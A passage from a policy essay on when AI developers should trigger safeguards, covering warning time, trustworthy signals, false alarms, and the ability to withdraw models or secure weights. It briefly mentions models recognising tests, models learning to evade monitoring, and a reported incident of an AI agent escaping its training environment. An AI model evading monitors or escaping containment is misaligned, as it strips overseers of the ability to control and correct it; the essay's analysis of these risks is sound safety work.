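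The trigger formula shows the difficulty with warning time. Suppose a developer must have new safeguards ready before its models can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of work, and the safeguards take eight months to build. If the task length models can handle doubles every four months, work on the safeguards has to start when models reach 40-hour tasks. If it doubles every two months, work has to start at 10 hours. In May 2026 METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so the 40-hour trigger would have been too high to measure reliably, and the best models had already passed the 10-hour one.

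Some safeguards take much less time. A developer can tighten a filter or limit a model's internet access within days. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Two weeks is long enough to run and study existing tests, but probably not to invent a better way of monitoring a model that has learned to evade existing monitoring. Starting on slow safeguards before any trigger is reached would help most, for the same reason that the Environment Agency now allows 10 to 15 years instead of 5 for planning its downstream walls.

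### A signal people can trust

AI developers run many of their own tests, and models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. Tide gauges used to plan sea walls don't have these problems, because the builders can't change the readings and the sea doesn't behave differently when measured. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* adds that companies justify releases partly by showing that a model can't do certain things, and that they are running out of tests hard enough to show it. A trigger that depends on a model failing a test stops being informative once the model passes, even if the real danger is still some way off.

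A trial that compares novices with and without a model's help is a better signal, because it measures something close to the harm and outsiders could repeat it. Real incidents are also better signals because they are harder to explain away than test scores, though they come late.

False alarms also do harm. Suppose a pause causes a loss of 1 and would prevent a loss of 50 if the danger is real. Pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 2%, but at that threshold 49 of every 50 pauses would be unnecessary. MacGillivray describes how overcautious tsunami warnings disrupted local economies and made people sceptical, and some later ignored genuine warnings and died. If companies obeyed only half of all alarms, each alarm would prevent half as much harm on average. Setting the trigger too low can therefore make it useless, so the people who set it should estimate how others will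 respond as well as how likely the danger is.

### Being able to turn back

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, and companies have shown that they can pause development. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin). One reason for shared rules is that a company that pauses alone may lose ground to competitors. OpenAI had earlier proposed an international organisation that could slow the most advanced development when necessary (The Decoder, *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*).

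Other steps can't be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards. Theft of the weights has the same result. A model also becomes harder to withdraw as hospitals, banks and governments come to depend on it, even if withdrawal remains technically possible.

The revised release plan succeeded in every future only because the developer could withdraw the model after a tenth of the period. If thieves copied the weights and stripped out the safeguards, r would equal p, and at p = 5% the payoff would be −43 however quickly the developer noticed. Security for the weights is therefore worth paying for before anyone knows where p lies in its range, because it keeps the other options open.
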